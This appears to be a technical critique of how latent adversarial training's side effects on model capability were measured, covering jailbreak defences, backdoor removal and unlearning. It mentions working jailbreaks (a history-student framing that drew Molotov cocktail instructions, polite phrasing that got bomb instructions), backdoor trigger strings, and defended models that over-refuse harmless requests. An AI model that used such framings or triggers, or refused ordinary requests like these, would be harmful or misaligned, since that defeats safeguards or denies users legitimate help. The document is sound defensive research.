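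The trade looks less favourable when compared with refusal training alone, which cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3 to 6.0 percent with no measurable loss of MMLU accuracy. Going from refusal training to RT-EAT-LAT prevented about 70 percent of the remaining successful attacks but accounted for the entire MMLU loss.

On Llama-2, most of the protection came from perturbing the embeddings. Adding the hidden-layer adversaries lowered the average attack success rate from 1.7 to 1.1 percent. It also reduced the MT-Bench score by 0.036, while MMLU and compliance rose slightly. If a 1.7 percent success rate is low enough for a product, its developer might reasonably prefer RT-EAT for its higher MT-Bench score.

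These success rates depend on the grader. After checking answers by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks graded as successful may have failed. They also ran a second grading program, which counts more attacks as successes. With that grader, the average success rate on Llama-3 was 43 percent for the original model, 18 percent after refusal training and 4 percent after RT-EAT-LAT. The hidden-layer adversaries also look more useful on Llama-2, where they cut the average from about 7 percent to under 4. The defences rank in the same order with either grader, but the second grader's results give more reason to accept the loss of capability.

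No defence blocked every attack. Working by hand, the team still got instructions for a Molotov cocktail from the LAT version of Llama-3 by posing as a student with a question about twentieth-century history.

### "Minimal side effects"

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that targeted LAT improves resistance to jailbreaks with "minimal side effects", but they don't define "minimal" or say in advance how large a loss would be too large. The phrase fits Llama-3's MT-Bench and compliance scores, which hardly changed, but it understates the 6 percent loss of above-chance accuracy on MMLU and the 7 percent fall in Llama-2's MT-Bench score. Their summary of all their experiments, "little or no tradeoff", is accurate here if it means "little", since the original chatbots had higher averages in every case.

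The wording is easier to defend as a comparison with other ways of getting similar protection. R2D2 left Llama-2 with worse scores than RT-EAT-LAT did and let more attacks through. LAT's side effects were small compared with those of the adversarial training available for chatbots at the time. But readers who see the phrase without the table could easily think the chatbot was about as capable after training as before.

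The claim is also narrower than it may appear. The abstract doesn't mention general performance. In describing their experiments, the team say they aim to remove bad behaviour with little change to behaviour "in typical use cases". They do not claim that every skill survives. A model could lose a rarely used ability altogether without contradicting them, but if it lost the ability to do something people ask of chatbots every day, that would count against the claim even if its MMLU and MT-Bench scores stayed level.

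The team also hypothesise that LAT can remove the parts of the network responsible for undesirable behaviour, which would explain why side effects should be small. They say that their results support this but don't yet confirm it. If training removed only those parts, a model should do as well as before on unrelated subjects such as accounting or European history. Llama-3's MMLU loss suggests that the changes went further. However, the loss may have been concentrated in MMLU subjects close to the harmful requests, such as computer security and virology. The reported score is an average over all 57 subjects, so it can't show whether this happened, though a breakdown by subject could.

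## Capability scores in the backdoor and unlearning experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues also used targeted LAT to remove backdoors and to make models unlearn particular subjects, and they again report little or no loss of general performance. However, they measured less in these experiments, none of which includes MT-Bench or a count of refused harmless requests. MMLU is the only capability score reported in all of them. The backdoor experiment adds a reward score, and one unlearning experiment adds a second exam, AGIEval.

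In each experiment, the team added LAT to an existing method that might itself lower capability scores, so only a further drop relative to that method alone is attributable to LAT.

### Backdoors and a score for safety

The team started with five backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B, made for a public competition, each with a trigger that made it answer harmful requests helpfully. The base method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. With LAT, the adversary's target was the harmful reply. The team ran the experiments twice, once without knowledge of the triggers and once with approximate triggers reconstructed by a competition entrant.

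The team scored the replies with a reward model from the same competition, a separate network trained to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. With the trigger present, the average reward was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after DPO and +1.9 after DPO with LAT, so DPO with LAT worked much better against the backdoors than DPO alone. The team also reported the reward without the trigger as "general performance", and the table shows it beside the MMLU scores. All five models scored 46.4 percent on MMLU before training.

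| Trigger | Reward before training | Reward, DPO | Reward, DPO-LAT | MMLU, DPO (%) | MMLU, DPO-LAT (%) | MMLU, DPO-LAT with approximate triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.640 | 3.557 | 3.077 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.160 | 4.389 | 4.332 | 46.6 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.480 | 4.127 | 3.915 | 46.5 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.360 | 3.895 | 3.947 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
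| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.330 | 4.035 | 4.009 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 44.1 |

Adding LAT lowered the reward most for the CalatheaOrnata backdoor, from 3.557 to 3.077. Averaged over all five backdoors, the reward fell only from 4.00 to 3.86, and for one it rose slightly.

This reward probably does not measure general performance at all. DPO raised the average from 2.2 to 4.0 while MMLU stayed the same, which is consistent with the replies becoming safer and the model becoming no more capable. A reward model trained on safety may not penalize a polite refusal to explain how to boil an egg, because the refusal is safe. Training a model to prefer harmless replies might also cause over-refusal, so a benign compliance rate would have been especially useful here.

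The MMLU results are easier to interpret. DPO alone did not lower the score, so the whole loss comes from LAT. That loss averaged 0.7 points without the approximate triggers and 1.1 points with them. Each loss is small, but LAT lowered the score in all ten comparisons, which would be surprising if it had no effect.

In the caption to these results, Sheshadri and colleagues state that LAT reduces MMLU by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. One result contradicts this. For the GlobalWarmingIsReal! backdoor with approximate triggers, the score was 46.4 percent after DPO and 44.1 percent after DPO-LAT, a drop of 2.3 points. That is about 11 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy, as much as Llama-2 lost after R2D2 training in the jailbreak experiment. The drop could be due to an unlucky training run or a misprint. Each MMLU score comes from a single model, with no repeat runs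 for comparison. The average reward for the same backdoor and triggers did not reveal the drop, as it was slightly higher after DPO-LAT (3.806) than after DPO (3.784).

Sheshadri and colleagues have released several of the models from which they removed backdoors with LAT, so anyone could still test them on MT-Bench or a set of harmless requests.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

The Harry Potter experiment builds on Who's Harry Potter (WHP), a method by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich. WHP replaces the books' distinctive names and details with generic ones, then fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-chat on the result. The team's own baseline, WHP-C (C for "contrastive"), also trains the model to predict the original books badly. In WHP-C-LAT, the adversary's target is the original text.

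To measure forgetting, the team had GPT-4 grade the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages by how much knowledge of the books they showed. A continuation scored 1 if it included an unmistakable detail from the books, 0.2 if it included only a typical one, such as a wizard, and 0 otherwise. The average is the familiarity score. The team measured it with ordinary prompts, with prompts in Spanish, with a jailbreak, with a summary of the books in the prompt, and with an excerpt in the prompt. The table averages those five scores. Its last two columns come from a second version of the experiment.

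| | MMLU (%) | Familiarity | MMLU, second version (%) | Familiarity, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 46.7 | 0.592 | 46.7 | 0.592 |
| WHP | 46.3 | 0.050 | 43.7 | 0.075 |
| WHP-C | 45.6 | 0.059 | 43.2 | 0.076 |
| WHP-C-LAT | 43.9 | 0.028 | 44.0 | 0.067 |

In the main version, WHP-C lowered the MMLU score by 1.1 points and LAT lowered it by another 1.7. Together they removed about 13 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy. These figures are hard to reconcile with Sheshadri and colleagues' introduction of the experiment as showing that LAT can make unlearning more robust "without sacrificing the model's performance on other topics". They also write that WHP-C-LAT Pareto-dominates the other methods on every measure except MMLU. But MMLU is the experiment's only measure of capability, so the claim of dominance does not cover capability retention.

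The trade should be judged against plain WHP, which had already cut familiarity from 0.592 to 0.050 while lowering MMLU by 0.4 points. Reducing familiarity further, to 0.028, lowered MMLU by another 2.4 points. Few developers would accept that loss to remove knowledge of a novel, but they might accept it to remove knowledge that is dangerous even in small amounts.

MMLU probably misses some of the damage too. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that Eldan and Russinovich's original WHP model had also unlearned material in related domains. The latent adversarial training paper shares five authors with that study but reports no test of neighbouring subjects, and the 0.4-point drop in MMLU from plain WHP gives little hint of such a problem. Lynch and colleagues also found that the WHP model answered questions about Harry Potter about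 as well as the original Llama-2, so a model can score low on familiarity and still retain much of its knowledge of the subject.

### A perturbation budget shaped like the data

The second version of the experiment changes the shape of the perturbation budget. An ordinary $L_2$ budget allows the adversary to move equally far in every direction, although activations naturally vary much more in some directions than in others. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, on activations from the Harry Potter text and its generic rewriting. They then limited the perturbation relative to that variation. If $\delta_k$ is the movement along direction $k$ and $s_k$ is the natural spread of activations in that direction, the two budgets are

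$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \sum_k \delta_k^2 \le \epsilon^2 \qquad\qquad \text{whitened:}\quad \sum_k \left(\frac{\delta_k}{s_k}\right)^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

Whitening rescales the directions so that all have equal spread. With a whitened budget of 1, an adversary could move 4 units along a direction whose spread is 4, but only half a unit along one whose spread is 0.5. This was meant to make perturbations resemble real changes of meaning, such as making a passage about Hogwarts look like one about an ordinary school. Casper and colleagues had tried a similar idea for individual neurons, without a clear benefit.

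Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the whitened version unlearned less but lost less general ability. If we compare finished models, the table supports only the first claim. WHP-C-LAT scored essentially the same on MMLU with whitening (44.0 percent) as without it (43.9 percent), but its familiarity score was more than twice as high with whitening, so a developer choosing between the two would take the unwhitened version.

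LAT's apparent improvement comes from lower baseline scores. LAT scored 1.7 points below WHP-C in the main version and 0.8 points above it in the second, but WHP-C itself fell from 45.6 to 43.2 percent between the two, and plain WHP fell from 46.3 to 43.7. Neither baseline has an adversary, so whitening can't have caused their decline. The more likely cause is that the team also switched from adjusting the model's own weights directly to training low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

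### Two exams after unlearning biology and cyber-security

To remove hazardous knowledge, the team tried two base methods on Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to predict hazardous documents badly and harmless text well. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations toward a fixed random vector on hazardous text and keeps them near their original values on other text. The team tested forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cyber-security on which guessing scores 25 percent.

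This is the only experiment in the paper with a second general exam, AGIEval. AGIEval collects questions from exams written for people, including college entrance tests, law school admission tests and mathematics competitions. It tests reading and reasoning more than MMLU does, but is also mostly multiple-choice. All figures are percentages.

| | MMLU | AGIEval | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cyber-security |
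|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 59.9 | 39.5 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| GA | 48.0 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 30.1 |
| GA-LAT | 56.6 | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 35.8 | 31.9 | 28.4 |
| RMU-LAT | 58.0 | 33.7 | 25.0 | 24.4 |

RMU lowered the MMLU score by only 0.7 points, but it lowered the AGIEval score by 3.7, and adding LAT lowered AGIEval by a further 2.1. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports a similar MMLU drop for RMU in a separate experiment, from 58.1 percent to 57.1.

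LAT accounts for most of the total MMLU loss (1.2 of 1.9 points), while RMU accounts for most of the AGIEval loss (3.7 of 5.8 points).

The AGIEval loss is also larger than it looks, because Zephyr started closer to chance there than on MMLU. If guessing scores 20 percent, as on five-option questions, RMU-LAT removed about 30 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy. If guessing scores 25 percent, it removed 40 percent. On MMLU, it removed about 5 percent. These estimates are rough because each evaluation used only 1,000 questions and AGIEval mixes question formats. Even so, "minimal side effects", which Sheshadri and colleagues also use to describe this experiment, fits the MMLU result much better than the AGIEval one.

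Some loss on subjects close to the hazardous material is expected. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU under the name CUT, reports Zephyr's MMLU scores by subject. The method preserved scores in college biology and college computer science, but scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply. Because MMLU averages 57 subjects, large drops in two of them barely change the overall score. Losses in those subjects can't easily explain the fall on AGIEval, which has little to do with viruses or hacking, so RMU seems to have done some broader damage that mostly doesn't show up in the MMLU average.

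With gradient ascent (GA), LAT *improved* both general scores. Plain GA lowered MMLU by 11.9 points and AGIEval by 9.3. Adding LAT recovered 8.6 points on MMLU but only 1.9 on AGIEval, so MMLU alone would again make capability retention look better than it was. Even the 1.9-point gain is uncertain, because the standard error printed for GA-LAT's AGIEval score is 6 points, ten times that of RMU-LAT, though the printed figure may be missing a zero. It is unclear why LAT improved the scores, but its extra tunable settings may have helped.

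GA-LAT is still a poor choice, because RMU-LAT beat it on all four scores in the table. The comparison between RMU and RMU-LAT is more relevant to a developer. Adding LAT to RMU brought both hazardous scores down to about chance. LAT also made forgotten knowledge somewhat harder to restore by retraining on two examples. Across both base methods, retraining closed 60 percent of the gap to the original model with LAT and 75 percent without it.

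### The missing test of writing

MT-Bench scores are available from a later experiment on a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods, three of them relevant to LAT, to make the model unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints per method and reported the one that best balanced forgetting with general ability.

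| | MMLU (%) | AGIEval (%) | MT-Bench (scale of 0 to 1) | Hazardous biology (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3 | 64 | 41 | 0.78 | 70 |
| Gradient difference | 52 | 32 | 0.13 | 25 |
| RMU | 59 | 42 | 0.68 | 26 |
| RMU-LAT | 60 | 39 | 0.71 | 32 |

RMU lowered Llama-3's scores by five points on MMLU and 0.10 on MT-Bench, and adding LAT lowered neither score further. This mildly favors LAT, but the LAT version also unlearned less, and it may have kept more ability simply because training changed it less. It also didn't resist tampering better. After the most effective attack on its weights or activations, its hazardous biology score rose to 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for RMU alone. AGIEval was no more sensitive than MMLU here. The AGIEval score rose by a point after RMU, so its larger fall on Zephyr may not carry over to other models.

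Che and colleagues found that the model trained with gradient difference, a close relative of GA, often struggled with basic fluency. It scored 0.13 on MT-Bench, although its MMLU and AGIEval scores suggest a weaker but still usable model. A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without being able to write a decent paragraph. In the targeted paper, plain GA left Zephyr with 48 percent on MMLU, and this model quite possibly could hardly write either. If so, LAT may have repaired its writing along with its exam scores, or only the scores.

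## What MMLU and MT-Bench can and cannot register

The gradient-difference model could score 52 percent on MMLU while barely able to write because MMLU, in its usual form, requires no writing. A program shows the model a question and its four options, followed by the word "Answer", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most likely of the four letters counts as the model's answer, and the program ignores all other tokens.

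Suppose the correct answer to a question about how a virus enters a cell is B. The table shows invented next-token probabilities before and after safety training.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| "I", as in "I can't help with that" | 0.01 | 0.950 |
| Anything else | 0.04 | 0.005 |

Both models are marked correct because each gives B a higher probability than the other three letters. But if a student asked the second model the question, it would nearly always refuse to answer.

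Some versions of MMLU would register refusals. The version in EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating language models, tells the model to think step by step and end with a line giving its chosen letter. A refusal has no such line, so it scores zero. This format is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it takes much more computation, and a model can lose marks just for formatting its answer incorrectly.

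### The missing chat template

The software around a deployed chatbot usually wraps each message in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The chatbot learns to refuse within this template. Without it, the model may continue the prompt as ordinary text instead of refusing.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) points out that researchers had been testing safety with the chat template and usefulness without it. A real product can't drop the template whenever a request is harmless. The paper argues that a model could therefore reject most requests in chat and still look highly capable on MMLU. It adds that leaving out the template also changes scores considerably, especially for small models, which often need careful prompting before they follow the pattern of the example questions.

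The main example is R2D2, a defence that trains a model against gibberish strings. Without a chat template, an R2D2 model scored 61.7 percent on MMLU, and Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chatbot built on the same base model, scored 60.3 percent, so the defence seemed to have done no harm. But on 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 per subject, asked with the template, R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr refused none. R2D2 also refused 23 of 40 harmless requests, including "Tell me a story".

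Xhonneux and colleagues' own defence, which perturbs only the input embeddings, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Trained this way, Zephyr refused 217 of the 5,700 questions, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini (a small Microsoft model) refused 20 each, and Gemma-2B refused five. These counts are relevant to LAT because Sheshadri and colleagues took the embedding-space part of RT-EAT-LAT from this method. However, Xhonneux and colleagues did not test a model trained with perturbed hidden layers, so the counts show only that the problem occurs in a closely related method.

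Even R2D2 refused only 5.4 percent of MMLU questions, far short of the near-total refusal that the argument allows for. If it would otherwise have answered 60 percent of those correctly, refusing them would lower its score by 3.2 points. That is still more than the 2.5-point loss that targeted LAT caused in Llama-3, so a hidden effect of this size could more than double the apparent damage.

Sheshadri and colleagues don't say whether they used a template for MMLU. They probably didn't, since the only evaluation program they name, in the unlearning experiments, is the one Xhonneux and colleagues cite when describing the standard practice of leaving the template out.

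### MMLU with the template on

Another team has since run the missing comparison on a LAT model, the Llama-3 checkpoint that Sheshadri's team released. *MIXAT* (2025) reports the checkpoint's MMLU scores with and without the template. The paper proposes a rival defence that trains the model on harmful requests that another model has rephrased to sound persuasive, and also perturbs the embeddings. The table also includes versions of this defence that use only one of the two techniques. All figures are percentages.

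| | Without template | With template | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 60.8 | 57.6 | −3.2 |
| LAT (released checkpoint) | 58.3 | 55.1 | −3.2 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 57.9 | 59.9 | +2.0 |
| Rephrased requests | 59.8 | 58.2 | −1.6 |
| Rephrased requests and perturbed embeddings | 58.4 | 59.3 | +0.9 |
| **Zephyr-7B** | 56.2 | 55.6 | −0.6 |
| R2D2 | 56.1 | 47.8 | −8.3 |

The original Llama-3 scores three points lower in *MIXAT* than in the targeted paper, probably because *MIXAT* compressed the models' weights to four bits each, which somewhat reduces accuracy.

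The released LAT checkpoint scores 2.5 points below the original Llama-3 both with and without the template, the same loss that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. There is no sign that the missing template hid extra damage to this model's exam performance. The R2D2 row shows that the test can reveal such damage. R2D2 matched Zephyr without the template but scored almost eight points lower with it. That gap is larger than 308 refusals would explain, so R2D2 may also answer exam questions less accurately in chat. But the appendix doesn't specify whether the models wrote out their answers or the program compared the four letters. If the program compared the letters, some refusals would go undetected even with the template.

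LAT looks worse when compared with the other defences. Without the template, all four defended versions of Llama-3 score within two points of one another, and LAT is slightly ahead of the version with perturbed embeddings. With the template, the other three score above the original model, and LAT falls 4.8 points behind perturbed embeddings. It's unclear why the others improve. Fine-tuning may have made them better at answering in the chat format, which would raise their scores without adding knowledge. A developer choosing among these defences by MMLU score could pick a different one depending on the template.

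### Sampling error on MMLU

The full exam has 14,042 test questions. Examiners could have written many others on the same subjects, and a model's score would have been slightly different on those. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the original Llama-3, with $p = 0.638$ and $n = 14{,}042$, the standard error of the MMLU score is 0.4 percentage points. For a score of 58 percent, like Zephyr's after RMU-LAT, on only 1,000 questions, it is 1.6 points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so an exam with a fourteenth of the questions has a little under four times the error.

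Sheshadri and colleagues report using "1,000 samples" for the unlearning experiments, which could mean 1,000 MMLU questions in total or up to 1,000 per subject. If it means 1,000 in total, the 1.2-point loss from adding LAT to RMU is smaller than the standard error of either score. If it means up to 1,000 per subject, they used nearly the whole exam, since very few MMLU subjects have that many questions, and the loss is much easier to distinguish from chance.

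Comparing two standard errors is too pessimistic, though, because both models presumably answered the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them alone. Only the questions on which exactly one model is right affect the gap. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, LAT made the model get 56 wrong that it used to get right, and get 44 right that it used to get wrong. The net loss is 12 questions, or 1.2 points. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of changed answers:

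$$\sqrt{56 + 44} = 10 \text{ questions}$$

A loss of 12 questions with a standard error of 10 could easily be chance. If the same proportions held on the full exam, the loss would be about 169 questions with a standard error of 37, which is unlikely to be chance. The team averaged over three training runs, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. They could have settled whether the loss was chance by publishing the number of answers that changed.

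The jailbreak result is more reliable. If that evaluation used the full MMLU test, Llama-3's 2.5-point loss amounts to about 350 questions, far more than the choice of questions can explain. In that case, variation between training runs is the larger source of uncertainty.

The "±" figures in the targeted paper cover only the variation between training runs. A method could score well because the questions happened to suit it, and its printed error would still be tiny if every run gave almost the same score.

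### A lost skill in a large average

Even a score with no sampling error can hide a serious loss. If a skill accounts for a share $w$ of the questions, and the model's accuracy on those questions falls from $a$ to $b$, the overall score falls by

$$w\,(a - b)$$

A model can lose a skill with little effect on its overall score. For example, 2 percent of the questions might test that skill, slightly more than the average MMLU subject's share. If the model used to get 80 percent of these questions right and now has to guess, which earns 25 percent, its overall score falls by only $0.02 \times 55 = 1.1$ points. On a 1,000-question test, it would go from 16 correct answers out of 20 to five. That loss of 11 is smaller than the roughly 16 answers by which the total could vary with the choice of questions, and a small improvement elsewhere could cancel it out.

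By the same arithmetic, Llama-3 would lose its 2.5 points if it could only guess on 4.5 percent of the questions, about two or three subjects of average size, and did as well as before on the rest. A medical publisher would want to know whether those subjects were anatomy and clinical knowledge.

A breakdown by subject clearly shows a fall from 80 to 25 percent even with 20 questions, where the standard error is about 9 points, and the fall is unmistakable with 250. But some of MMLU's 57 subjects will move by several points through chance alone, so readers should focus on large drops, or on drops in subjects named in advance.

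A breakdown can't reveal losses in skills that MMLU doesn't test, for which $w$ is zero. The exam does not require a model to translate a letter, write a working program or keep track of a long document. It also tests recognition more than recall, because the right answer is always among the choices. A model that can no longer produce a fact unaided may still pick it out from three wrong alternatives.

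### Eighty prompts and a grader

MT-Bench measures some of what MMLU misses. It has ten prompts in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. The model has to write its answers, and Xhonneux and colleagues confirm that they ran the test with the chat template on, so a refusal lowers its score.

MT-Bench detected at least some of the damage to R2D2. Zephyr scored 7.28 out of 10 and the R2D2 model 5.74, although their MMLU scores without the template had suggested no damage. But the average doesn't show what caused the drop. Refusing about a quarter of the prompts would produce it if the grader gives each refusal the minimum score of 1, but so would answers that score about 1.5 points lower on every prompt.

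The wording of the prompts matters too. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed while chatting with the R2D2 model that it refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?" It would also explain how to build a bomb if they asked politely. The training requests were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their grammar as well as their content. The team suggest that such a model can seem useful on MT-Bench because the prompts there vary more in style. Sheshadri and colleagues partly guard against this problem in their compliance test, whose harmless requests imitate the harmful ones, but not in their MT-Bench score.

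The single-turn version of MT-Bench drops the follow-up questions, which may require the model to rewrite its first answer under a new constraint or solve a harder variant of the same problem, so it can't detect a model that loses track of a conversation after one exchange. Most answers are a few paragraphs long, which is too short to show whether a model starts repeating itself after several pages. None of the prompts requires the model to operate another program and respond to its output.

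MT-Bench can also miss errors in exact answers, because the grader gives each reply a single score for accuracy, relevance, depth and detail. Suppose a prompt asks for the three payment dates in a contract. The original model lists them correctly in one plain sentence and scores 7 out of 10. The trained model gets one date wrong but adds a friendly summary and neat headings, and also scores 7, although its answer is much worse for someone who has to make the payments. The standard version of MT-Bench gives the grader reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, which should reduce such grading mistakes, but prompts in the other categories have none.

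Model graders also have well-known faults in safety research. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that these graders are worse than humans at judging whether a reply is harmful, and that many count any non-refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. MT-Bench graders have a different task, but they could make a similar mistake by rewarding a reply that looks like an answer without checking it closely enough.

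### How far an MT-Bench score can move by chance

*MIXAT* evaluates some of its models three times and reports standard deviations below one point on a 100-point scale, such as 0.5 for the original Zephyr. It concludes that randomness in these evaluations isn't significant. That is a fair conclusion about the grader's inconsistency, but all three evaluations used the same 80 prompts, and a different set might suit one model better than another.

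A rough calculation gives the likely size of this second error. Suppose that the difference between two models' grades on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of ten. The standard error of the average difference is then

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.17$$

or 0.017 on the 0-to-1 scale that Sheshadri and colleagues use. The true figure could be higher or lower, since 1.5 is a guess. If it is about right, Llama-3's loss of 0.010 after RT-EAT-LAT is indistinguishable from zero, while Llama-2's loss of 0.047 is probably real. A difference of 0.02 between two defences would say very little about which is better.

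MT-Bench is more sensitive than MMLU to a collapse in a whole category, because each category makes up an eighth of the score. If a model's coding grades fell from 8 to 3, its average would drop by about 0.6 out of ten, which a reader would notice. Llama-2's smaller loss could still come from a fall of almost four points in a single category.

In an independent test of Llama-3, *MIXAT* reports MT-Bench scores of 73.3 out of 100 for the original model and 67.3 for the released LAT checkpoint. That is a loss of six points, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found a loss of one point. Repeated grading wouldn't produce a gap that large. The compressed weights may have hurt the LAT model more than the original, or the released checkpoint may be one of the weaker of the three training runs. The grader may also have differed, since the *MIXAT* team used GPT-4o and the original model scored ten points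 lower in their test than in the targeted paper. The near-perfect retention of chat quality in the targeted paper therefore depends on details of the test and isn't a settled property of the model.

### Gross damage, and the limits of any set of tests

The two benchmarks are still sensible first checks. For MMLU, the model only has to read each question once and write nothing, so a team can test every checkpoint it saves. MT-Bench needs only 80 short answers. Because so many papers report MMLU, readers can compare defences from different teams, provided they look at the drop in score from each paper's starting model instead of the raw scores.

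The two benchmarks can also detect models that training has badly damaged. *MIXAT* reports training two LAT versions of Zephyr with the published code. One of them scored 22.9 percent on MMLU, down from 56.2, which is slightly below chance and about what a model would score by always choosing the same letter. Its MT-Bench score fell only from 61.4 to 54.4 out of 100, a smaller loss than R2D2's. It could evidently still hold a reasonable conversation, so it may have lost the ability to handle the multiple-choice format more than the knowledge being tested. The gradient-difference model had the opposite problem. Neither benchmark alone would have exposed both failures, which is a good reason to use them together.

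Demanding a test of every skill would be unreasonable. Rando and colleagues explain that accuracy on a fixed test set was a natural measure when a model had one task, but that people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks, and a model's usefulness depends on the user and the context. A critic can always name another ability that the developers of a defence did not check. Adding benchmarks covers more abilities but never all of them, and each new benchmark has its own format and sampling error.

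That excuses the targeted paper for not testing everything, but it doesn't justify reading steady MMLU and MT-Bench scores as evidence about skills that neither benchmark covers. Other researchers later tested LAT models on science questions and school arithmetic, for instance, and those results can't be inferred from the two averages. The team could also have published MMLU scores by subject for its unlearning experiments without running another test, because the evaluation program it used there calculates them before averaging.

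## How training on benign text holds the scores steady

LAT models keep most of their MMLU and MT-Bench scores partly because training includes the benign loss, a term designed to preserve ordinary behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training on harmless text alongside LAT can make training more stable and reduce side effects. They published no scores for a model trained without the benign loss, so the size of its effect on the scores is unknown.

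### A balance between two losses

A simplified model shows why the perturbation budget alone doesn't determine how much ability a model keeps. Suppose that training shifts the model by an amount $w$, that each unit of shift lowers the defence loss by $a$, and that the benign loss rises with the square of the shift. Training then minimises

$$-a\,w + \tfrac{b}{2}\,w^2$$

which is lowest at $w = a/b$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, the model shifts by 0.5. A larger budget gives training more to correct, which raises $a$. If $a$ doubles, the shift doubles to 1, but a developer who also doubles the weight on the benign loss gets back to 0.5. A real model has billions of weights, and its defence loss levels off eventually, but the tension is the same. A steady MMLU score could come from gentle perturbations or from a benign loss heavy enough to offset rough ones.

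In the jailbreak experiments, the formula adds the two losses without weighting either one. When the team unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU, they gave a weight of 1,200 to the term that keeps the model's activations on harmless text near their original values.

### Imitating UltraChat or staying close to the original

The harmless text in the jailbreak experiments came from UltraChat, a large collection of English conversations that other researchers had generated with ChatGPT. Sheshadri and colleagues used it in two ways. For Llama-2, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce UltraChat's answer $y_i$ to each prompt $x_i$:

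$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign, SFT}} = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

For Llama-3, they compared the new model's predictions with those of a frozen copy of the original, whose weights are $\theta^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign, KL}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\theta^*}(y_i \mid x_i)\;\|\;P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\,\big]$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in the text, it adds up over every possible next token $v$:

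$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v P_{\theta^*}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\theta^*}(v)}{P_\theta(v)}$$

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and the reply can open with only two tokens, "First" or "Sure". The original model gives "First" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2. If the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is

$$0.8\,\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

The table compares this with the supervised loss, which depends on how UltraChat's answer happens to begin.

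| New model's probabilities | KL loss | Supervised loss if UltraChat has "First" | Supervised loss if UltraChat has "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" 0.80, "Sure" 0.20 (unchanged) | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| "First" 0.50, "Sure" 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "First" 0.95, "Sure" 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The KL loss is lowest when the model stays as it was, whereas the supervised loss is lower when the model changes to match UltraChat more closely. That change could improve the model if UltraChat's answers are better than its own, but it will teach the model to write worse answers if they are worse.

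The KL loss also has no effect until the defence loss has changed the model, because the new model and the original start out identical. Even then, it barely penalises small changes. Lowering the probability of "First" from 0.80 to 0.79 adds about 0.0003 to the loss, while lowering it to 0.70 adds 0.026, more than 80 times as much. A model can therefore drift slightly on many predictions with little penalty.

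Sheshadri and colleagues report that the KL form generally performed better and helped more capable models keep their abilities. They suggest that it preserves ability better when the harmless text is poor relative to the model. Their advice is useful because they tried both forms, but they don't give scores for the two on the same chatbot.

### What imitation costs in chat quality

*MIXAT* offers some indirect support. Its team trained Zephyr-7B with several defences that used a supervised loss on benign text. The table includes one LAT model and three models trained with other adversaries. ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The last column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the team's attacks succeeded. All figures are out of 100.

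| | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 56.2 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 100.0 |
| LAT, supervised benign loss | 22.9 | 31.7 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 54.5 | 78.2 | 53.7 | 67.5 |
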